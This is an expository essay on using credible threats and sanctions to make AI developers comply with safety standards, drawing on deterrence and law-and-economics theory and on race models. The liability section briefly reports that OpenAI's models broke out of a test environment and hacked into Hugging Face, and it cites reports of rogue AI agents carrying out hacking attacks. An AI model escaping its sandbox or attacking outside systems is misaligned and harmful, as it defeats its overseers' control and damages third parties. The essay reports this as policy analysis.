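# Sanctions and credible threats as enforcement against refusal of AI safety standards

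## Threats, sanctions and refusal: the basic ideas

Governments that set safety rules for artificial intelligence usually penalize developers that refuse to follow them, for example with a fine or a ban from the market. Penalties are costly to impose, and they come after the refusal, when an unsafe system may already be in use. A government would much rather have developers comply because they believe it will carry out the threat. Research on economic sanctions and on the regulation of older industries bears on whether such threats can secure compliance without being carried out, and since 2025 governments have begun to provide cases involving AI.

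A *safety standard* is a requirement on how developers build, test, secure or release an AI system, whether it comes from a law, a code or an agreement between states. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, describes a standard as a detailed and agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough". He argues that standards need incentives for companies to follow them and evidence that companies do. Threats are one such incentive, but they depend on standards clear enough for developers to follow and on evidence that lets enforcers find and punish breaches.

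A *sanction* is a penalty for refusing or breaking a standard. A *threat* is an announcement that a sanction will follow if the target does not comply. Targets know that threats are easy to make, so a threat's effect depends on whether it is *credible*. A threat is credible if the target believes that the threatener will carry it out, usually because the threatener would have reason to do so once the target had failed to comply.

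Some invented numbers show how this works. A government threatens to bar a popular model from its market if the developer skips a safety test, and the developer skips it. Barring the model would now cost the government 6 units in angry users and lost business, while letting it pass would cost 3 in added risk. Backing down is cheaper. A developer that can do this sum in advance ignores the threat. Now suppose that letting the model pass would cost 8, because every other developer would skip the test too. The ban has become the cheaper course, the developer can see that it has, and so it runs the test and the ban never happens. (The target's side of the sum is the expected penalty, the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability of suffering it.)

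A threat must also come with a promise not to punish those who comply. The economist Thomas Schelling makes this point in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, his 1966 book on military threats. He points out that "one more step and I shoot" can stop a man only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops. Similarly, if a developer expects a fine whether or not it runs a safety test, the threat of a fine gives it no reason to run the test.

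### Refusal, cheating and exit

Developers can escape a standard in three ways. *Refusal* is openly declining to accept or follow it. *Cheating* is accepting it and then secretly breaking it. *Exit* is leaving the market or jurisdiction where it applies.

A company can refuse a standard outright, as Meta did in July 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had just published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Eight days later, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic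 and Microsoft. Refusal can also be partial, as when Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still binds it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The penalty for refusing is therefore indirect. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

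One alleged case of cheating concerns SB 53, California's law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the law sets a low floor, requiring developers to adopt a safety plan of their own choice, be honest about it, and not violate it. In February 2026, his group accused OpenAI of failing to do so when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was over whether the model had enough autonomy to require extra safeguards. The group said that OpenAI could not prove it didn't, and that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. When the article appeared, it was not yet known whether California would investigate. Even if the group was right about the breach, misreading an unclear rule in good faith is different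 from cheating in secret, and outsiders will often struggle to tell the two apart.

Exit is harder to illustrate, and the closest AI example is a precaution against it. In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ended a long investigation of OpenAI's restructuring plans. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists, among the concessions he secured, a commitment that the company would remain in the state. Officials do not usually seek such a promise unless they think the company could at least conceivably leave. California also had a good deal to lose, and a company in that position can use the prospect of leaving as a threat of its own. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) put AI-related venture capital in the state at $366 billion in 2026, about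 half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and connected the money to the state's move from budget deficit to surplus.

Open refusal and secret cheating call for different threats. Open refusal needs no investigation, since everyone knows that Meta did not sign. A developer considering open refusal may doubt that the government will act or that the sanction will outweigh the gains from refusing. A cheat may also expect to go undetected, so a fine that would deter an open refuser may not deter a cheat. Deterring cheats also requires spending on detection. Brundage lists published information, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers as the main sources of evidence. SB 53 includes some of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a ban on retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks, and a duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days,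 or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

The obvious sanctions are weak against exit, because the threat of a market ban does not deter a firm that has already decided to leave that market. Sanctions can deter exit only if they still affect the firm abroad, such as by controlling the chips it would need wherever it went, if other states adopt the same standard, or if the market is too valuable to give up.

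These threats also interact. A heavy penalty for open refusal, combined with weak inspection, gives a reluctant developer a reason to sign and then cheat, which would increase the number of signatures without improving safety.

### Stopping a release and reversing one

Schelling coined *compellence* for a threat meant to make someone stop an action or begin a new one, and contrasted it with *deterrence*, a threat meant to keep someone from starting. A motorist who parks across a road deters another driver, because he can sit still and leave the other to decide whether to collide. Threatening to ram a parked car to make it move is harder, because the driver making the threat has to start moving and appear unable to stop.

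A condition set before release, such as "Do not release this model without the test results, or we will fine you", is deterrence. The regulator can then wait for the developer to make the next move. Demanding that the developer withdraw a model already on sale is compellence, which is harder for the regulator. The developer can obey the first demand by doing nothing, but must act to obey the second. The second demand also needs a deadline, because without one, in Schelling's phrase, "tomorrow never comes". The regulator must specify whether the withdrawal covers existing customers or only new ones, and whether it covers companies that have built the model into their own products. Since a compellent punishment often has to continue until the target acts, the regulator must also be able to withstand its own share of the harm for that long.

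Demands to stop work already under way are also compellence, although they can sound preventive. In 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The work was already in progress, so OpenAI would have had to change what it was doing to meet his demand.

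Compellence can still succeed, at least outside AI. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It published preliminary findings in October 2025 and made a set of Meta's commitments legally binding in November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will reach the tool for flagging illegal content within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, which covers another part of the investigation, explains that fines can reach 6% of a company's global annual revenue. On Meta's 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion, the maximum would be at least $12 billion. Meta agreed to change its product with that threat in the background, but the process took over two and a half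 years, and the company was allowed four more months to make the changes. That pace may be tolerable for online forms, but developers replace their leading AI models faster.

Schelling observes that when the forbidden act is a single, irreversible step, a failure of deterrence is final. Publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone with suitable hardware run it, is such a step. The developer can take down its own copy but cannot recall the copies others have made.

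The line between the two sorts of threat is also easy to cross gradually. Schelling's example is a child who is told to stay out of the water but dips his feet from the bank, then stands up, then starts wading. A developer facing a pre-release condition could run a model inside the company, then offer it to a few partners, then sell a "preview". Each step looks too small to punish. By the time the regulator is sure that a release has happened, it must ask for a withdrawal, which is harder to get than a delay before release.

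### The sanctions and who holds them

The main sanctions available against an AI developer differ in what they take away, and different bodies control them.

| Sanction | Who can impose it | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | A regulator, or a court when an official sues | Money; the product can stay on sale |
| Market exclusion | A government, regulator or court with authority over that market | Sales of one product, or of everything, in part or in whole |
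| Loss of procurement | Government departments, and companies that buy AI | Contracts |
| Loss of chips | States that control the trade in advanced chips | Capacity to train and run models |
| Liability | Courts, in suits by officials or injured parties | Damages, or freedom to operate as before |
| Publicity | Watchdogs, journalists, regulators, anyone with evidence and an audience | Trust among customers, staff and investors |

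Sanctions can overlap. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that under SB 53 the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and the Midas Project's complaint put OpenAI in the press before any official had acted. Insurers can add pressure through premiums, and investors through the terms of loans. Brundage would prefer fines under a US federal law, but he wants several sources of pressure at once, partly because companies may differ in whether they fear lawsuits or insurance costs more.

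Liability differs a little from the others because it usually attaches to harm or deception, and the defendant need not have refused any particular standard. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The Los Angeles Times describes the legal grounds as public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Such law is a permanent threat and covers conduct that no standard yet mentions, but a developer learns exactly what the law required of it only after a court has ruled.

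The body that writes a standard often cannot impose the sanction that would hurt most. A US state, for example, can sue a developer but does not control chip exports. Such a body can credibly threaten only what it can impose itself or persuade others to impose.

### Why a threat that works is hard to see

Sanctions fall mainly on those who did not yield to the threat, so records of sanctions omit the cases in which the threat alone worked. This is the *selection effect*. Suppose that a regulator threatens to ban 100 firms unless they adopt a standard. Ninety comply. The regulator bans the ten that refuse, and two of them then yield. A researcher who looks only at the bans will conclude that sanctions work 20% of the time, even though 90% of the firms complied under the threat alone.

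Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) explains why most successful coercion between states should end at the threat. A sanction hurts both sides, and a target that would rather concede than suffer it does better to concede early. Drezner's data on trade and regulatory disputes support this prediction. In the simplest version of the model, where each side knows the other's preferences and can adjust its demands to any size, nobody ever imposes a sanction, because either the threatener makes no threat or the target gives in. Sanctions occur in practice when these assumptions fail, for instance when one side misjudges how determined the other is.

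Cases missing from the record can be failures as well as successes. Drezner points out that targets like to conceal that they gave in, and threateners like to conceal that they backed down. Suppose the regulator quietly drops its threat against five of the ten refusers, and the two firms that later yield are among the five it bans. The record would then show a success rate of two in five, or 40%, even though only 20% of the threatened firms yielded.

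The opposite error is to credit the threat with all 90 firms that complied. Perhaps 70 of them would have adopted the standard anyway, because their customers wanted it or because they already did most of what it required. In that case the threat changed the decisions of 20 of the 30 firms that would otherwise have refused. If all 90 would have complied anyway, it changed none. The regulator's records would be the same in each case. The threat could even reduce compliance, since threats can put off those who were willing to comply. Schelling recalls that US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw no vital interest in the island of Quemoy, off the Chinese coast, but held that the United States could not accept leaving it under duress.

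Both the California suit and the EU code raise this difficulty. OpenAI had promised tighter controls on its agents and more isolated test environments before California sued, so if those safeguards appear, the lawsuit may not be the reason. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, which implies that the threat produced the signatures. But some of the companies may have signed because the code asked for little that they were not already doing.

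Deterrence makes it even harder to tell whether a threat worked. Schelling notes that the Soviet Union could always say it had never meant to attack Western Europe, but could not claim it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. Similarly, a developer that runs a test before launch can say it always intended to, while one that pulls a product off the market has visibly given way. Because it is easier to comply without appearing to give in, the threats that succeed most easily also leave the least evidence that they worked.

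Correcting the selection effect requires a record of threats, including those that ended quietly. Trade and regulatory disputes between states are useful because the threats are often public, and regulators of older industries sometimes keep their warnings on file. Correcting the opposite error requires an estimate of what the target would have done without a threat. Experimenters can get one by threatening some groups and not others, though the stakes are small and the settings artificial. Historians of regulation can look for *general deterrence*, the effect of punishing one firm on other, unpunished firms. Mathematical models can show what a developer with given costs and beliefs ought to do, which helps researchers decide what to look for, but they are not evidence that real developers behave that way. The AI cases are too few and too recent for statistics. They are mainly useful for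 showing the order of events, especially what a company had said it would do before anyone threatened it.

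## When a threat is believed

A developer that is thinking of refusing a standard has to weigh a gain it can be fairly sure of against a penalty that may never come. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats all rule-breaking as this kind of choice. A person offends if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a developer that cares only about average outcomes, the condition for compliance is

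p × S > G

where p is the probability of the sanction, S is its size and G is the gain from refusing. If skipping a safety test saves 4 and the fine is 10, the developer runs the test when it thinks the fine is more than 40% likely.

Only the product of p and S matters, so a regulator can trade one for the other. A fine of 10 imposed half the time has the same expected cost as a fine of 100 imposed one time in twenty. Becker points out that the second policy is cheaper, because catching and convicting people requires police, judges and juries, while raising a fine adds almost no expense. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the best policy in his model is a very large penalty with a probability close to zero. If they dislike risk, the case for rare and severe penalties is stronger. He thinks this may explain why courts in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain and America harshly punished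 the few offenders who were caught.

The argument fails for offenders who like risk, because they would rather gamble on a rare large penalty than face a frequent small one. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of punishment. In his framework, this means that those offenders liked risk. A company that expects to fail unless it releases a model soon might gamble in the same way, although data on these crimes can't show whether it would.

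The p in the condition is also the developer's own estimate, which may be wrong. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, argues that people respond to how likely they think punishment is, and that experiencing a sanction matters because it changes their next estimate. If a regulator doubles its inspections, the increase has no deterrent effect until developers notice it.

Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control for the US Department of Justice, infers from the same condition that, oddly, a regulator punishes least under the strictest policy and most under one that is slightly too weak. Suppose that refusing gains the developer 4, and the regulator slowly raises the expected penalty from zero. Below 4, the developer refuses every time, and the regulator inflicts more and more punishment without deterring it. Just above 4, the developer stops refusing, so the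 punishment stops too. With many developers whose gains differ, punishment falls gradually.

### Penalties larger than the target can pay

Larger penalties can make up for a lower chance of punishment only up to a point, because nobody can pay more than they own (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't, or spend too little on safety after building it, because it can lose at most $100 million.

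This limit sets a minimum for the probability in Becker's condition. To be deterred, a developer that gains 4 from refusing and owns 50 must face at least an 8% chance of losing everything, however large a fine the law allows. If it owns only 5, the chance must be at least 80%, and if it owns 3, no fine can deter it.

Shavell finds that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which frees a firm from liability if it takes proper care, than under strict liability, which makes it pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Suppose a firm owns 30, an accident would do 100 in harm, and a precaution costing 4 cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. The precaution is worth taking for society because it saves 10 in expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm expects to lose 6 without the precaution and 7 with it, including the 4 it spends, so it doesn't take the precaution.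 Under a negligence rule, the firm takes it, because spending 4 removes an expected liability of 6. A safety standard that protects developers who meet it from liability may therefore persuade a poorly funded developer to take precautions when ordinary liability would not.

Other remedies each have a drawback. Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay for the harm it is likely to cause, but if the insurer can't see how careful the firm is, the firm may take less care than before, because its own assets are no longer at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that asset requirements can keep out firms that ought to be allowed to operate, because a firm may be able to cover the average harm from its activity but not the worst accident. Lawmakers can extend liability to a parent company with more assets, or threaten managers with prison. They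 can also require precautions before the firm starts operating, which avoids the problem of limited assets but only works if the regulator knows which precautions to require.

### The refusal game

Becker treats the probability of punishment as fixed, but when a developer refuses openly, the regulator has to decide whether to punish it, and the developer has to guess which it will do. In a simple game that models this situation, the developer first complies or refuses. If it refuses, the regulator either imposes a sanction or lets the refusal pass. The developer loses 4 if it complies, 10 if it is sanctioned, and nothing if it refuses and goes unpunished. The regulator loses 2 if it imposes the sanction.

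| After a refusal | Developer | Regulator with only this case | Regulator with later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator lets it pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The regulator imposes the sanction | −10 | −2 | −2 + 3 = +1 |

*Backward induction* solves the game by starting from the last move and working back to the first. A regulator with only this case to consider loses 2 by imposing the sanction and nothing by letting the refusal pass, so it lets the refusal pass. The developer can foresee this. It would lose 4 by complying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. The sanction would hurt the developer far more than complying, but this doesn't change its decision because it knows the regulator won't impose the sanction.

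Now suppose that imposing the sanction also earns the regulator 3 in future compliance, because other developers are watching. If the developer refused, the regulator would be better off by 1 if it imposed the sanction, so it would do so. The developer therefore compares 4 with 10 and complies, and the regulator never uses the sanction.

Developers will often be unsure which kind of regulator they face. If a developer believes the regulator will act with probability q, its expected loss from refusing is 10q, so it complies when q is above 0.4. This is Becker's condition again, but the probability now reflects the developer's belief about the regulator's motives.

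With a larger sanction, the developer will comply even if it thinks the sanction is less likely to be imposed. If the sanction is 20 rather than 10, the developer complies when it puts that probability, q, above 0.2. But larger sanctions often cost more to impose. If imposing the sanction of 20 costs the regulator 5 and still earns only 3 in later compliance, the regulator won't use it, and a developer that knows this can safely refuse. A moderate fine can therefore be a better threat than a total ban. Becker notes that a fine costs society roughly nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, since others receive what the offender pays, while imprisonment burdens other people too. A ban on a popular AI product is closer to imprisonment because it also hurts the product's users.

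The game also holds the cost of complying at 4. In models of AI races that cost depends on what rivals do.

### Reputation and the last case

The outcome of the refusal game depends entirely on the 3 units of future compliance, and according to a well-known argument, such gains can disappear. Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) describes a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

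If everyone reasons backward from the last town, all 20 rivals enter and the chain never fights. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to scare off, so the chain will share the market. The twentieth rival knows this and enters whatever happened earlier. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the twentieth rival, so the chain has no reason to fight there either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Yet fighting the first few rivals to scare off the rest seems obviously better, because if three price wars kept the other 17 out, the chain would earn 85, compared with 40 from sharing every market. Selten found the gap between the backward reasoning and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought that explaining how people really act would require a theory of limited rationality.

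A regulator that knows which case will be its last is in the position of Selten's chain store. Most regulators don't know this, so the backward argument has no final case to start from, and the threat can stay credible indefinitely. A situation in which developers always refuse and the regulator never acts can also last indefinitely. An official about to leave office, or an agency whose mandate expires next year, is closer to the chain store's position.

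In reply to Selten, Rosenthal argues that a player in such a game should instead put a probability on each later move, as in an ordinary decision under uncertainty. A rival in Selten's game should then stay out if it thinks a price war is more than 50% likely.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, keep the strict reasoning but add a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. Their approach can be applied to a refusal game in which two developers face the same regulator in turn. Each developer initially sees a 20% chance that the regulator is committed and always punishes refusal. Otherwise, the regulator is ordinary, losing 2 if it imposes a sanction and gaining 3 if the next developer complies. If there were only one developer, it would refuse, because it would need to see a 40% chance of punishment to comply.

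With two developers, an ordinary regulator has a reason to bluff. If it lets the first refusal pass, it reveals that it is ordinary, and the second developer will refuse too. But if it punished every refusal, the second developer would learn nothing from a sanction. In equilibrium, the ordinary regulator punishes the first refusal 37.5% of the time, the rate at which a sanction raises the second developer's belief that the regulator is committed from 20% to 40%. The first developer then faces a 20% chance of being punished by a committed regulator and a 30% chance (37.5% of the remaining 80%) of being punished by an ordinary one. This 50% total gives refusal an expected cost of 5, so the first developer complies.

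The first developer would comply if its starting belief were above 16%. Each further developer in the queue multiplies that threshold by 0.4, so with ten in the queue, a starting belief of about 1 in 10,000 is enough. A regulator with many cases can therefore benefit greatly from uncertainty that would be no use to it in a single case.

This kind of reputation is strongest at the start of a long series of cases and weakens towards the end, as the ordinary regulator has fewer future cases in which to benefit from it. It is also fragile, because a single unpunished refusal reveals that the regulator is the ordinary type. When a developer complies, the next one learns nothing about how the regulator would have responded to a refusal. Regulators can also base future enforcement on a firm's own record, as in Harrington's model of repeat enforcement, where firms with past violations face closer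 inspection.

### Giving up the choice

Even a regulator that expects no later cases, and so has no reputation to protect, can make its threat credible by removing its own option to do nothing. Intending to carry out the threat isn't enough. Schelling observes that nations have sometimes made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came.

One way to make a threat credible is to make the penalty automatic. For example, a developer's licence could lapse by law on a set date unless the developer has filed its test results. The loss of 2 that made the one-time regulator back down would then no longer matter, because no official would have to decide whether to impose the penalty. *Credible commitments*, a set of lecture notes on threats between states, compares a deterrent threat to a trip wire set up in advance.

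Automatic penalties are rarely fully automatic, since a legislature can repeal them and an official can often grant a waiver. Their credibility depends on how damaging it would be to switch them off. If the regulator would lose 5 from a waiver, through lawsuits and embarrassment, it will let the sanction take effect and lose 2 instead. If it would lose only 1 from a waiver, the developer can expect to get one.

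Another method is to give the decision to an independent body that has less to lose from enforcement. Suppose most of the 2 comes from lost investment and angry voters, which worry a minister much more than a technical agency. The agency might lose 0.5. If it also gains 1 in professional standing from enforcing its rules, it will act even if there is only one case. Delegation fails if the minister can overrule the agency or cut its budget when it becomes inconvenient.

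A government can also pay some of the cost of enforcement early. The political scientist Slantchev argues that threats between states have little effect without military measures that show a commitment to fight. A regulator might similarly hire investigators, draft the order and find replacement products for users before the deadline. If it has already paid 1.5 of the total cost of 2, only 0.5 remains when the refusal comes, and a much smaller benefit will then justify acting.

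An automatic penalty applies even if the developer missed the deadline because the standard was unclear, or if the government has since learned that the ban would do more harm than the model. Developers can also bind themselves. A developer that signs contracts promising customers a release by a set date may raise its cost of complying from 4 to 12, and then a sanction of 10 is no longer enough to make it comply, even if the sanction is certain. If the regulator had visibly committed itself first, the developer would have had good reason not to sign those contracts.

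### What the target gets for complying

The refusal game quantifies Schelling's point that a threat must come with a promise not to punish those who comply. The developer complies only if it believes that refusing would raise its chance of being sanctioned by more than 40 percentage points. If it expects a 90% chance of a sanction for refusing and none for complying, it complies. If it expects the same 90% chance for refusing but a 60% chance for complying, the difference is only 30 points and it refuses, although it believes the threat.

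A reputation for toughness can be useless or even weaken the incentive to comply. If a regulator becomes tougher, the chance of punishment might rise from 90% to 100% for developers that refuse a standard and, because the regulator now punishes on thinner evidence, from 60% to 75% for those that comply. Refusing would then add 25 percentage points to a developer's chance of punishment, down from 30.

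Expecting further demands has a similar effect. Suppose a developer faces a sanction of 10 for refusing a standard that costs 4 to meet. It would accept that standard by itself, but if it expects agreement to lead to a second and a third at the same cost, it will count the total as 12 and may prefer to take the sanction at the start.

Regulators can reassure developers by publishing exactly what counts as compliance, by ending a penalty automatically when the missing test results arrive, or by promising to leave a standard unchanged for some period. The last promise is awkward for AI because a regulator may learn next year that a model has dangers nobody had thought to test for, and want to tighten the standard. Promising not to tighten it would make compliance more attractive but the standard less safe. A published timetable for revisions might be a reasonable compromise, since developers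 could then consider the later costs when deciding whether to comply.

### More refusers than sanctions

So far the regulator has been able to punish everyone it wants to. Real regulators have a limited number of investigators and limited time in court. Suppose a regulator can impose only one sanction of 10, and if several developers refuse, it picks one at random. There are three developers, and complying costs each of them 4.

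| Number of developers refusing | Expected penalty for each refuser |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.3 |

If all three comply, none of them wants to be the only refuser, because that would cost it 10 instead of 4. If all three refuse, none wants to comply alone, because its cost would rise from 3.3 to 4. Both situations are stable with the same developers, costs and regulator, so which one occurs depends on what the developers expect of each other. With these numbers, a developer refuses only if it thinks each of the others is more than about 83% likely to refuse, a demanding condition that a group already refusing meets.

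Kleiman calls this problem *enforcement swamping* and illustrates it with a car park. Each day 1,000 commuters choose between paying $10 to park legally and risking a $30 ticket, and one ticket-writer can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each driver's expected fine is only $3, so they keep parking illegally. If nearly everyone parks legally, an offender is sure to get a ticket, so drivers keep parking legally. The tipping point is at 300 illegal parkers, where the expected fine is exactly $10.

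The car park needs extra ticket-writers only temporarily. Four ticket-writers would raise the expected fine to $12, and every driver who stopped breaking the rules would increase the risk for the rest. Once most drivers had stopped, three of the four ticket-writers could move to another car park. Kleiman argues that ten might be cheaper than four in the end, despite $30,000 in fines on the first day, because people notice that a fine is certain much faster than they notice a change in the odds.

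Warnings can speed this up further. If 90% of the drivers believed an announced crackdown, the original ticket-writer could deal with the rest. Kleiman warns that announcing a crackdown without preparing one is risky, because an unfulfilled threat makes later threats less believable, including those by other agencies. He treats bluffing as a matter of degree. An agency that promises to ticket every offender but can ticket only 10% of them is bluffing. If it can ticket 70%, the same promise may be honest, as long as the agency has good reason to think the warning itself will deter the other 30%.

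A regulator that can't expand can still get people to obey by announcing whom it will punish first. Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, shows this with two people, Al and Bob, who each face a cost of $10 for obeying a rule and a penalty of $15 for breaking it. The enforcer can punish only one of them. Al moves first and sees that if he breaks the rule, Bob will too, which leaves each of them with an expected penalty of $7.50. That is less than the cost of obeying, so both break the rule. If the enforcer announces that it will punish Al whenever both break the rule, Al obeys. Bob would then be the only offender if he broke the rule, so he obeys too, and the enforcer punishes nobody.

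The same announcement works on the three developers. The first on the list faces a certain penalty of 10 if it refuses, so it complies. The second is then first among the possible refusers, so it complies too, and then so does the third. The regulator needs only its one sanction, but it must be able to treat similar companies differently, and the company listed first may well challenge that in court. Kleiman points out that almost any order will do, as long as the targets can work out their place in it.

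Without a list, an early public refusal can be very damaging. If the three developers decide in turn and the regulator waits until all of them have chosen, the first can refuse, confident that the others will then be better off refusing too. If the regulator acts quickly, the first refuser loses that confidence because it faces the whole sanction before anyone has joined it. *Reaction time* (2025) finds something similar in a model of an authority that wants to deter people from supporting a movement. When everyone acts at once, as in a demonstration, the authority's ability to punish many people is crucial. Deterring people who act at different times, as on social media, can take fewer resources.

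Kleiman concedes that even the reformed car park is vulnerable if all 1,000 drivers agree to park illegally on the same day, though he thinks commuters are unlikely to organize this. A few large AI companies could do it far more easily, and could defeat even the priority list. If all three refuse, the company at the top pays 10 instead of 4, losing 6, while the other two save 4 each. Those two could cover the first company's loss from their combined savings of 8 and still come out ahead. An open payment would be hard to defend, but a shared legal fund might partly serve the same purpose. To make a joint refusal unprofitable, the regulator's single sanction would have to exceed 12, the three companies' combined cost of compliance.

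## Mathematical models of AI developers facing penalties

Several groups of researchers have modelled AI developers who face penalties, in some cases during a race where a careful developer may lose the whole market to a careless one. The researchers chose their numbers by hand and didn't fit them to data on real developers, so a regulator can't use the models to work out how large a penalty an actual company would need. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question which regulations would steer AI development towards safety.

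### A race between two developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers racing to be first with a powerful AI product. Each works either safely or unsafely in every round. Safe work costs 1 a round and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work costs nothing and proceeds faster, for example at speed 1.5. The two share an income of 4 each round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. The race takes about 100 rounds of safe work. If the winner has worked unsafely, a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned.

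The prize is so large that the other sums barely matter. A safe developer takes 100 rounds to finish, which makes the prize worth 100 a round, so two safe developers competing with each other can expect about 50 a round each. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one and finishes in two-thirds of the time, which makes the prize worth 150 a round. If the risk of disaster is 50%, the unsafe developer can expect 75 a round.

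| Expected earnings per round, at a 50% risk of disaster | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 75 | 37.5 |

Both developers earn more if both are safe than if both are unsafe. But whatever the rival does, each earns more by being unsafe.

Han and colleagues then place 100 such developers in a population where they race in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its earnings with another's and tends to copy the other's approach if it earns more. If half the population is safe, a safe developer earns 25 on average and an unsafe one about 56, so unsafe work spreads.

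With an unsafe speed of 1.5, safe work spreads on its own once the risk of disaster exceeds 78%. Below 33%, the developers as a group earn more by working unsafely, because they gain more from the extra speed than they lose from disasters. They face a dilemma only between 33% and 78%, where each developer earns more by working unsafely but all would earn more if everyone worked safely. For an unsafe speed of s, this dilemma zone runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s).

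Han and colleagues tried adding developers that start safely and then copy their rival's last move, a strategy that sustains cooperation in many repeated games. It made no difference here. A developer that waits one round before cutting corners falls behind, and its rival keeps the lead because both then move at the same speed. Threatening to drop a safety standard if a rival does is therefore too weak to sustain cooperation in this race.

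### Slowing the unsafe, speeding up the safe

The 2020 paper next adds developers that work safely and punish any rival that worked unsafely in the last round. The punisher gives up some of its own speed to slow the rival down. In practice, punishment might mean reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it.

Strong punishment works even when it is very inefficient. If the punisher gives up as much speed as it takes from its rival, and takes enough to stop the rival completely, neither reaches the prize. The payoff of 75 that an unsafe developer could earn against a safe rival then falls to zero, and punishers do better than unsafe developers across the whole dilemma zone. This success isn't stable, because once everyone is safe, developers that never punish earn the same as those that do. They can therefore drift into the population, and unsafe developers can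 then exploit them.

Ordinary fines are much less effective. Han and colleagues found the same results when unsafe developers were sometimes caught and lost their earnings for that round. Those earnings are a share of the 4 that the two developers split each round, which is trivial beside a prize of 10,000. On the figures in the table, a fine would have to exceed about 31 a round, nearly eight times their combined income, to close the gap between 56 and 25. A sanction that delays a release may therefore deter much more than one that takes some of this year's revenue, if the race has one enormous prize. The case for delay over fines is weaker if the market has room for several winners.

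Punishment can also slow development when speed would be beneficial. At a 10% risk of disaster, two unsafe developers earn 67.5 each and two safe ones earn 50 each, yet safe development still spreads if punishment harms its target a lot and the punisher little. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. That label rests on the strong assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. Together, the two unsafe developers earn 35 more than two safe ones. If their disasters harm outsiders by more than 35 a round on average, society is better off when both develop safely.

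The paper compares punishment with rewards, in which one safe developer speeds up another, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. A reward that slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the receiver by 3 lowers the risk at which rewarders beat unsafe developers from 78% to 44%. Rewarders stay rare, however, because safe developers that accept help without giving any do better. In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe work at least as well as rewards do, except when rewards slow the giver a lot but speed up the receiver far more. At low risk, rewards have the advantage of not holding back fast development. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards while the risk is unknown, but think penalties may work better once it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

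### Leaving developers free to refuse

A regulator that knew the risk of a new technology could limit punishment to unsafe work that was harmful, but the risk often becomes clear only after people have adopted the technology. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a rule meant to work without this knowledge. Before the race, the two developers can agree to work safely, and the agreement holds only if both accept. If one accepts and then works unsafely, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down, but nobody punishes a developer that openly refuses the agreement.

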